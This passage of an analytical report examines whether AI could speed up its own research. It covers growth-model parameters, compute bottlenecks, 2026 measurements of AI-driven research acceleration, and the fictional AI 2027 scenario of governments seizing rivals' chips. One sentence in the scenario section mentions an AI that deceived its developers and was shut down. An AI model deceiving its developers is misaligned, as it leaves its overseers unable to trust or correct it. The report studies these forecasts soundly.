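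Another obstacle is the length of training runs. If each new model takes three months to train, developers can't produce a new generation every five days. Doubling efficiency halves the time needed to train an equally good model, so they could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. But that part of the gain wouldn't make the model better. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new training run.

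### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If the same is true of AI, a self-improving system would need more and more effort for each gain, and Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last long.

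Eth and Davidson reply that their model already includes this effect. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress slows only if β is above λ. Over those four decades of chip data, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or a little over 20 times in all, while research effort doubled about four times. That is about 5 doublings in transistors for each doubling of research effort, the same ratio as Davidson's separate estimate for the graphics chips that run AI. If every doubling in chip performance had also doubled the number of researchers, chip progress would have accelerated, even though each doubling was harder than the one before.

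So the economists' finding is compatible with an intelligence explosion, but Thorstad's objection is stronger for software than for chips. Estimates of the ratio are much closer to 1 for software, and the ratio must eventually fall as software approaches the best the hardware allows.

Eth and Davidson think that limit could be far away. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations between birth and working age, while the largest AI training runs were close to 10²⁶ when they wrote. Matching the brain's efficiency would allow a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. This comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth and has no clear equivalent in the computation used to train an AI. It also doesn't show how much effort the last few doublings would take.

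### How difficulty changes the value of hardware

Suppose one project has twice the hardware of another, both start with the same software, and neither learns from the other. With λ = 0.6, the larger project improves its software 1.52 times as fast as the smaller one does at any given level of software. How far ahead it gets depends on β.

If β is above λ, the growth equation implies that A^(β−λ) rises at a constant speed of (β−λ) × C^λ. After a long time t, the starting level hardly matters, so

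A ≈ ((β−λ) × C^λ × t)^(1/(β−λ))

Software quality at any late date is therefore proportional to C^(λ/(β−λ)). The table shows the effect of doubling C. The one-year figures assume that the smaller project starts at one doubling a month.

| β | λ/β | Larger project's software ÷ smaller project's, after one year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 4 |
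| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The differences are so large because each gain in software acts like more hardware. When λ/β is 0.8, doubling the hardware leads to 0.8 doublings of software. Those act like another 0.8 doublings of hardware and lead to 0.64 more doublings of software, and so on. The series adds up to four doublings of software, a factor of 16. When λ/β is 0.5, it adds up to one doubling, a factor of two. The larger project also has twice as many chips, so in the long run it can do 32 times as much research as its rival when λ/β is 0.8, and four times as much when λ/β is 0.5.

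In this model, extra hardware is therefore less valuable when algorithms are harder to develop. The 2010 argument implies the opposite, because a program that takes longer to invent has more hardware to run on once it exists.

When algorithms are harder to improve (a higher β), the gap in software quality at any given date is smaller, but the smaller project takes longer to reach the larger one's present level. Whatever β is, the smaller project needs 1.52 times as long as the larger one to reach any given level. If β is 0.75, the larger project improves its software 20-fold in 3.6 months and the smaller one in 5.5, a lead of about two months. If β is 1.2, they need 8 and 12 months, a lead of four months.

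If λ is above β, there is no longer a multiple like 16. The larger project reaches runaway growth first, and its lead becomes enormous before the smaller project reaches the same stage. If the larger project takes eight months to get there, the smaller one takes about twelve.

These gaps would be much smaller if discoveries leaked. If every improvement reached the smaller project immediately, both would have the same software, and the larger project's only advantage would be having twice as many chips.

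### Loops through chips and the economy

Hardware won't stay fixed, and its growth can sustain software progress even if λ is below β. Once growth is steady, software's growth rate equals λ/(β−λ) times that of hardware. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently done, software improves 39-fold (2.5⁴) a year when β is 0.75, but only 2.5-fold when β is 1.2.

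AI can also speed up the growth of hardware. It can help design better chips, build and run the factories that make them, and raise the output of the whole economy, which pays for more research and more factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these feedback loops combine. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output finances more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

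In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. A simplified calculation shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose λ/β for software is 0.8, so each doubling of AI's research work leads to 0.8 doublings of software. Suppose also that doubling AI's work adds 5% of a doubling to the effort in chip research, where λ/β is 5. This leads to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings of chip performance. Each doubling of AI's work therefore produces 1.05 doublings of research capacity in total, slightly more than the 1 needed for growth to accelerate.

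Eth and Davidson note that the ratio for chips is probably somewhat too high, because chips also got cheaper through practice and mass production. Better chip designs also don't help AI until someone manufactures and installs the chips.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise economic growth in every case. Automating research alone would speed up this rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it. These slower loops could be more certain than the software loop. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, they might transform society over five to twenty years, while the software loop might need only a few months.

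The software loop helps the leading project more than the other loops do, because a company can run it inside its own data centers, keep the results secret and finish several rounds before competitors find out what it has learned.

Chip design can favor one project too. Google already designs its own TPUs, and a company with better AI could design chips that suit its models and that nobody else can buy. But it would still depend on TSMC to manufacture them and on other companies for memory, and these suppliers also serve its competitors. If Nvidia uses AI to improve its chips, all its customers benefit.

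Expanding chip production involves many companies, so a leading AI company can't speed it up much without helping manufacturers such as TSMC, equipment suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, and power companies. Once they produce more, anyone can bid for the additional chips, and the leader gets a larger share only if it can pay more or has signed contracts in advance. The economic loop spreads the gains even more widely, because growth raises many companies' revenue and the amount investors can lend them.

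The size of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether AI progress can accelerate through software improvements alone. If it can, one project might get far ahead within months. If acceleration also requires new factories and economic growth, AI could still transform the world, but competitors would have years to copy methods, hire staff and buy chips.

### Evidence from 2026

No AI yet does all the work of AI research, so nobody can observe the complete loop of AI improving its own software. But researchers can measure how good AI is at parts of that work and whether companies that use it are progressing faster.

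In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill that AI developers call research taste. On each of eight problems, such as selecting training data for a language model, the AI under test described the experiments it wanted, and a separate AI coded and ran them. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The researchers also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

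Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score with half the compute. An average attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. For a company short of chips for research, better research taste is worth about as much as faster chips, because the company gets the same results from its experiments sooner.

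The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Both trends are possible if scores improve slowly late in an attempt. An AI that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, so a small gain in quality can mean a large reduction in the compute needed to match the expert.

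The problems also suited AI because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. They also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this isn't a weakness specific to AI. The finding suggests that the measured progress comes from tuning and recombining known methods. If those gains run out and further progress needs new ideas, β could be higher than recent experience suggests.

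METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

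Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and including models from other companies gives an estimate of 1.4 times. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

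Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

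The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's results to revise its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. One reason is that, in the growth equation with λ = 0.6, making progress 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.4 times the research effort.

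All the group's forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations of recent trends suggest that AI will be able to replace these researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also ran its own, more detailed model and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

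That last date deserves less weight than the others. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. The forecasters haven't worked out what was wrong with their model, and selecting the few runs that happened to match doesn't fix the error.

A speedup of this size could occur with λ/β above or below 1. If AI raised research effort 2.4-fold and then stopped improving, progress would jump to 1.7 times its old speed, then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. Evidence for λ > β would be a growth rate that keeps rising because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes METR's finding of no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. But Anthropic's hardware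 has also been growing very quickly, so its record can't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress. The finding appeared in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, and Decrypt explained it in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to additional compute and investment in the organization. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By Amdahl's law, the work that still needs people would limit the overall speedup.

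Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors. An interview is weaker evidence than internal measurements, and AI can help with much of the work without speeding up overall progress. The pace may also have changed after October.

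If Anthropic really was speeding up in the autumn while Google DeepMind was not, Anthropic was gaining on a company with far more money for chips. Such a difference can widen a lead even if the compute ratio stays the same, but the difference lasts only until the slower company's AI becomes equally useful for research.

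## Whitfill and Wu's estimate: can research labor replace compute?

Most ideas in AI have to be tested, usually by training a model, which takes chips. But the growth model in which AI improves its own software assumes that more AI researchers always means proportionally more research. If a company gained a million AI researchers overnight and no extra chips for experiments, it would soon have far more ideas than it could test. How much its progress sped up would depend on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure this at AI companies and got two opposite answers from the same data.

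### A ceiling on research

Economists often use this formula for work that needs two inputs:

R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is research compute, L is labor from people or AI, and α is the weight of compute. K, L and R all start at 1. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of chips can make do with more labor. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labor becomes less and less useful without extra chips. At σ = 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a car for every driver on shift.

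When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so even unlimited labor can't raise research effort above

R = α^(1/ρ) × K

With α = 0.5 and K = 1, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−1) = 2 when ρ = −1. The table shows research effort for several values of σ with the same α and K.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
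| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, 32 times the effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so if two companies both have all the AI labor they can use, the one with twice the research compute does twice as much research. At the starting point, when labor is scarcer, doubling compute alone raises effort only about 1.4-fold.

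But the ceiling also stops that lead from compounding. In the earlier model with λ/β = 0.8, a project with twice the hardware ended up with software 16 times as good, because each improvement acted like more hardware. At the ceiling, better software only supplies more AI labor, which the project can't use, so twice the hardware leads to software only about 1.7 times (2^0.8) as good. A follower can't overcome a compute bottleneck by adding AI researchers, and neither can a leader, which has to buy more chips to pull far ahead.

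### How Whitfill and Wu measured it

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of labor and compute that will do the research it wants. The formula for R then implies

ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, a company with a σ of 1 will use ten times as much compute per employee. With a σ of 0.5 it will use about three times as much, and with a σ of 0 it will use the same amount as before.

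The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The analysis uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed add up to only 25. Most of the figures are estimates.

| Quantity | How they measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes staff who do no research |
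| Wages | DeepMind's accounts, OpenAI's for 2016–2018, and job postings and salary websites for the rest | Much guesswork outside the accounts |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for speed | Uncertain mix of chips |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year if a company released no major model |
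| Research compute | One third of training compute | Relies on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

### Why one change reverses the answer

In the alternative version, research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

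An example shows how the answer can flip. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as many operations per researcher. Meanwhile, its largest models come to need 100 times as much compute.

| | Counting operations | Counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Falls to a tenth | Rises tenfold |
| Quantity per researcher | Rises 100-fold | Stays the same |
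| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

In the middle column, the company bought far more compute when the price fell. In the last column, it kept buying just as many experiments even though they got more expensive, as if it couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate. That test is weak because they calculated research compute as a fixed third of training compute, so once the analysis includes training compute, headcount is almost the only thing left to explain. This fixed ratio also makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same every year, so it will appear not to respond to price. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

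Companies also scaled up training because bigger models worked better, and the baseline method may count this as a response to cheaper compute. The baseline estimate is less stable than the main result suggests. With data from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it might be below 1. Calculating compute prices another way gives 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, with a ceiling of roughly 300-fold if α is 0.5. The frontier estimate of σ stays close to zero or below it in every check.

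The difference matters for self-improving software because σ affects what it takes for progress on fixed hardware to accelerate indefinitely. If σ is above 1, the condition λ > β from the growth model still applies. If σ is exactly 1, λ/β must be above 1/(1−α), which is 2 when α is 0.5. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Davidson's doubts about an early bottleneck

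Tom Davidson, who helped develop the growth model, had addressed the objection a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and equipment. That elasticity implies a ceiling of about six.

Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to equipment varies about twofold, while automated research might raise it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do that in days or weeks. And factory data show the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess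 among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but weaker evidence for any particular higher number. Whitfill and Wu at least use data from AI companies, but they too treat all workers as equally good, and their data cover years when AI did little research.

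A more fundamental objection is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both K and L doubles R, whatever σ is. The ceiling then rises as software improves, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β.

This works only if the useful experiments stay the same size. A company might instead use each efficiency gain to build a more capable model, and then it would need to test ideas at that model's scale. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth rates of 4–5 times a year for training compute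 and 3.3 times a year for the world's stock of AI chips. At those rates, the number of frontier-size runs the world's chips can support falls to about a fifth in five years.

But the leading companies make much of the progress, and their compute has recently grown about as fast as their training runs, so they may have been able to run at least as many such experiments as before. Small tests can also mislead when an invention's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. The *TasteVal* results support Davidson's view that better choices can save compute, since the best AI needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempts. However, every experiment there fit on one chip.

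Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling of two would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of progress. They could stop failing experiments early, improve every part of the software and look for methods that need few large experiments, such as better tools built around an existing model, and only one of these routes has to work. Based on conversations with AI researchers, Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In the table, the choice of ρ within that range makes little difference with ten times the labor and a threefold difference with a thousand times. With a million times the labor, progress speeds up 24-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 1,000-fold if ρ is 0.

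Davidson notes that a skeptic can accept a lower ceiling, because nobody has observed research with nearly unlimited labor. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### What companies spend on research compute

Davidson sets α at 0.5 and treats it as less important than ρ. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, α is compute's share of the budget, and company accounts suggest that this share is above half. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $2.9 billion for things other than compute. Even if all $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, the $4.1 billion for research and training compute would have been 59% of the research budget.

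Raising α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. When σ is 1, acceleration would also require λ/β to be above 3 instead of 2. But the budget share can't be used to infer σ, because a company can spend two-thirds of its budget on compute whether or not labor could replace it.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. About a tenth went to final training runs, and the rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. OpenAI therefore spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. If compute limits research, those ratios could become research leads of similar size, apart from what the smaller companies learn from others.

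A company that can copy proven methods should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but excluding its video model, Hailuo, removes most of the difference. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Learning from the leaders evidently doesn't save these companies most of the cost of exploration.

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 60% of that goes to research and model development, in line with Dylan Patel's figures, that would be $30 billion, six times what it spent on them in 2024.

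AI systems that do research now use a growing share of research compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. When AI does the research, labor and experiments use the same chips, and a company chooses how to divide them. A rival with twice as many chips can double both, which doubles its research effort at any value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute.

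### Two calculations from 2026

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, examines a different kind of substitution, between AI labor and human labor, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli objects to models in which enough copies of a weak AI can replace a brilliant researcher. By the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led work on the original GPT models.

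The model instead divides research into many tasks and has two main parameters. When AI technology improves by 1%, the efficiency parameter η gives the percentage increase in the work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. The capability parameter μ gives the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Progress on fixed hardware and with a fixed number of people keeps accelerating only if

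λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

where σ is now the elasticity between research tasks. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks and waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability does, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli turned each condition into a ratio that has to be above 1. For efficiency, he combined several estimates and found that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07. For capability, he used the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which doubled every 131 days. He estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the part due to better software, he got a ratio of 3.45.

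Both ratios are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The model also leaves out the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied. It uses compute only to run AI researchers, and Tadepalli notes that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model." If experiments are a necessary complement to labor, adding them could only lower the 49%. One of his alternative figures suggests that the efficiency ratio might fall from 1.07 to 0.80 if experimental compute is counted as a research input. Inputs would then have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and some of the past gains would be attributed to the growth in experimental compute.

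Whitfill and Wu also contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. It examines how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, rather than estimating σ. By its rough calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

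The actual gain was probably lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. The best models gained about 16 points over the same period, so productivity rose about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Self-reports like these are probably too high, and people's work is only one input to research. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase in the gain per point. If the fourfold gain had come entirely in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%.

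### The missing experiment

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and his colleague Tom Cunningham wrote that they didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill and Wu had said in 2025 that they planned randomized trials to measure σ directly. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed such trials among the things AI companies could do.

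A company could give its teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so the paper suggests replacing some of the people with AI labor. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking managers about doubling labor may not settle much, though, because few could guess precisely enough to distinguish a low σ from a high one. With α = 0.5, doubling labor raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58. With 100 times the labor, the increase is twofold if σ is 0.5 and 35-fold if σ is 2.58. A company couldn't hire that many people for a test, but it could run 100 times as many AI researchers on a small project while keeping the chips for experiments fixed.

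## AI 2027 and the seizure of other people's compute

A company that can't buy or rent enough chips could take a rival's, or a government could take them on its behalf. The most detailed account of this is a fictional scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of the two endings, the US government shuts down OpenBrain's American competitors and moves most of their compute to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* describes its story as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after that, so the later numbers are more useful as a worked example than as a prediction.

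### Who has the chips and how they use them

Dean (2025), one of the scenario's five authors, worked out its hardware numbers in *Compute Forecast*. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company's share would also rise, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

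Dean then guessed how that company would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI for misbehavior | 2% | 4% |

In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because he expected that any more of them would run short of chips for experiments. That is still enough for about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine whether labor can replace compute in AI research, but Dean assumes that it mostly can't. OpenBrain therefore wants its rivals' chips even though it already has so many AI researchers.

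### China pools its chips

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts to nationalize AI research. Companies at first share only ideas, but by the end of the year they share models and divide work among their data centers. A group led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to one site at a nuclear power station. By August 2027 that site has 5 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of the national total.

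According to the notes to AI 2027, even a determined state would start with only half the compute, because much of the rest runs social networks and other services or sits in many small clusters. Companies have also promised some of the new chips to other buyers.

Pooling a country's compute can't give a project more than the country's share of the world total. If DeepCent has half of China's compute, getting the other half doubles its supply, as much as it would gain from six months of fourfold yearly growth. But in AI 2027, all of China has only 10% of the world's compute by August 2027, half as much as OpenBrain. Some Chinese officials therefore want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. A blockade would cut off most of OpenBrain's new supply, though it would give China no compute.

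In the AI 2027 scenario, the DeepCent site has 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for Horinger, one of the largest real sites in China.

The assumption that China smuggles in advanced chips has more support. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least two data centers linked to Megaspeed, a company the US has blacklisted, contained Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which the US had not approved for export to China. But in the scenario, China smuggles in about 450,000 H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, and two data centers are weak evidence for that quantity.

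### The transfer to OpenBrain

In AI 2027, the American government draws up a plan in August 2027 to seize trailing companies' compute, and carries it out that November in the "slowdown" ending. OpenBrain has just shut down its best AI because it deceived its developers, and replaced it with a more transparent one, Safer-1. The old AI could make research 70 times as fast as without AI, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast, and DeepCent catches up. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry toward national defense, to close the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

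OpenBrain's share of world AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the AI Futures Project assumes that the 20% that OpenBrain does not get is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure. These figures fit Dean's forecast that Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta will together use 45% of the world's compute for advanced AI at the end of 2027. OpenBrain's gain of 30 percentage points would be two-thirds of those four companies' share.

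The extra chips don't fully make up for the loss of the better AI. OpenBrain's research slows 3.5-fold when it switches to Safer-1, and 2.5 times the compute would speed it up by at most about 2.5-fold. But OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute instead of twice as much. By February 2028 it is ahead again, with AI that speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also help OpenBrain regain the lead, slowing DeepCent's progress by 25% at first and later by 40%.

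### What a seizure is worth

One way to value a seizure is by how long the company would have needed to get the same compute through ordinary growth. OpenAI's compute recently grew fourfold a year, and Dean assumed 3.4-fold growth for the leader. Epoch AI calculates that under OpenAI's plans through 2027, its data center capacity might grow only about 2.5-fold a year.

| Seizure | Gain in compute | Worth at 4-fold growth | At 3.4-fold | At 2.5-fold |
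|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 50% of world compute | 2.5 times | 8 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| The same, if seized chips are half as useful | 1.75 times | 5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| From 12% to 100% | 8.3 times | 18 months | 21 months | 28 months |

The last row shows an extreme case, in which a country with China's share takes every AI chip in the world. At fourfold growth, even that equals only a year and a half of growth. Training with 2.5 times as much compute adds 0.15 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a little over a quarter of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

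Delay makes a seizure less valuable. Suppose OpenBrain needs six months to put the 30 units of seized chips to work, and its own compute doubles from 20 units to 40 in the meantime. The seized chips would then multiply its compute by 1.75 instead of 2.5.

Taking chips also leaves the former owner with less compute, but in *AI 2027* this weakens only OpenBrain's American competitors. Google, the nearest of them in Dean's forecast, has 16% of world compute, which by hardware alone would put it about two months behind OpenBrain, and the seizure removes it from the race. DeepCent, the Chinese project, loses no chips, so buying the same number of chips would have helped OpenBrain just as much against China.

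A seizure also happens only once, while a company can reinvest its revenue every year. Dean expected the leader's share of world compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year without any seizure, which would take it from 20% to 50% in a little over two years. A seizure saves those two years, but a company that already has half the world's compute can at most double it by taking the rest.

Taking chips could also slow later growth. Some of the chips were serving customers whose payments helped finance the next data center. Investors who had seen a government take over data centers for nominal compensation would probably be more reluctant to build new ones.

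The extra chips can still have a compounding effect through software. In Eth and Davidson's growth model, the size of this effect depends on λ/β, the return on research effort. If hardware stays fixed after a 2.5-fold jump and no discoveries leak, software eventually becomes 39 times as good as it would have been without the jump when λ/β is 0.8, but only 2.5 times as good when λ/β is 0.5. Seized chips, like any extra hardware in the model, therefore help less when algorithms are harder to improve.

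### How much of the hardware the new owner can use

Most of OpenBrain's work can run on scattered chips. Copies of a finished model can serve customers, generate training data or monitor other copies from different buildings. Small experiments can also run separately. The main exceptions are training runs, which take 20% of the compute in late 2027, and the largest experiments.

In a training run, all the chips work on one set of parameters and must keep exchanging their adjustments to it. Dean expected the leading model to have about 10 trillion parameters in early 2027. At two bytes per parameter, a full exchange is 20 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second and 1.6 seconds over a link a thousand times as fast. A run needs many thousands of exchanges, so a seized data center with slow connections can't usefully join it unless the developers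 find a way to exchange much less data.

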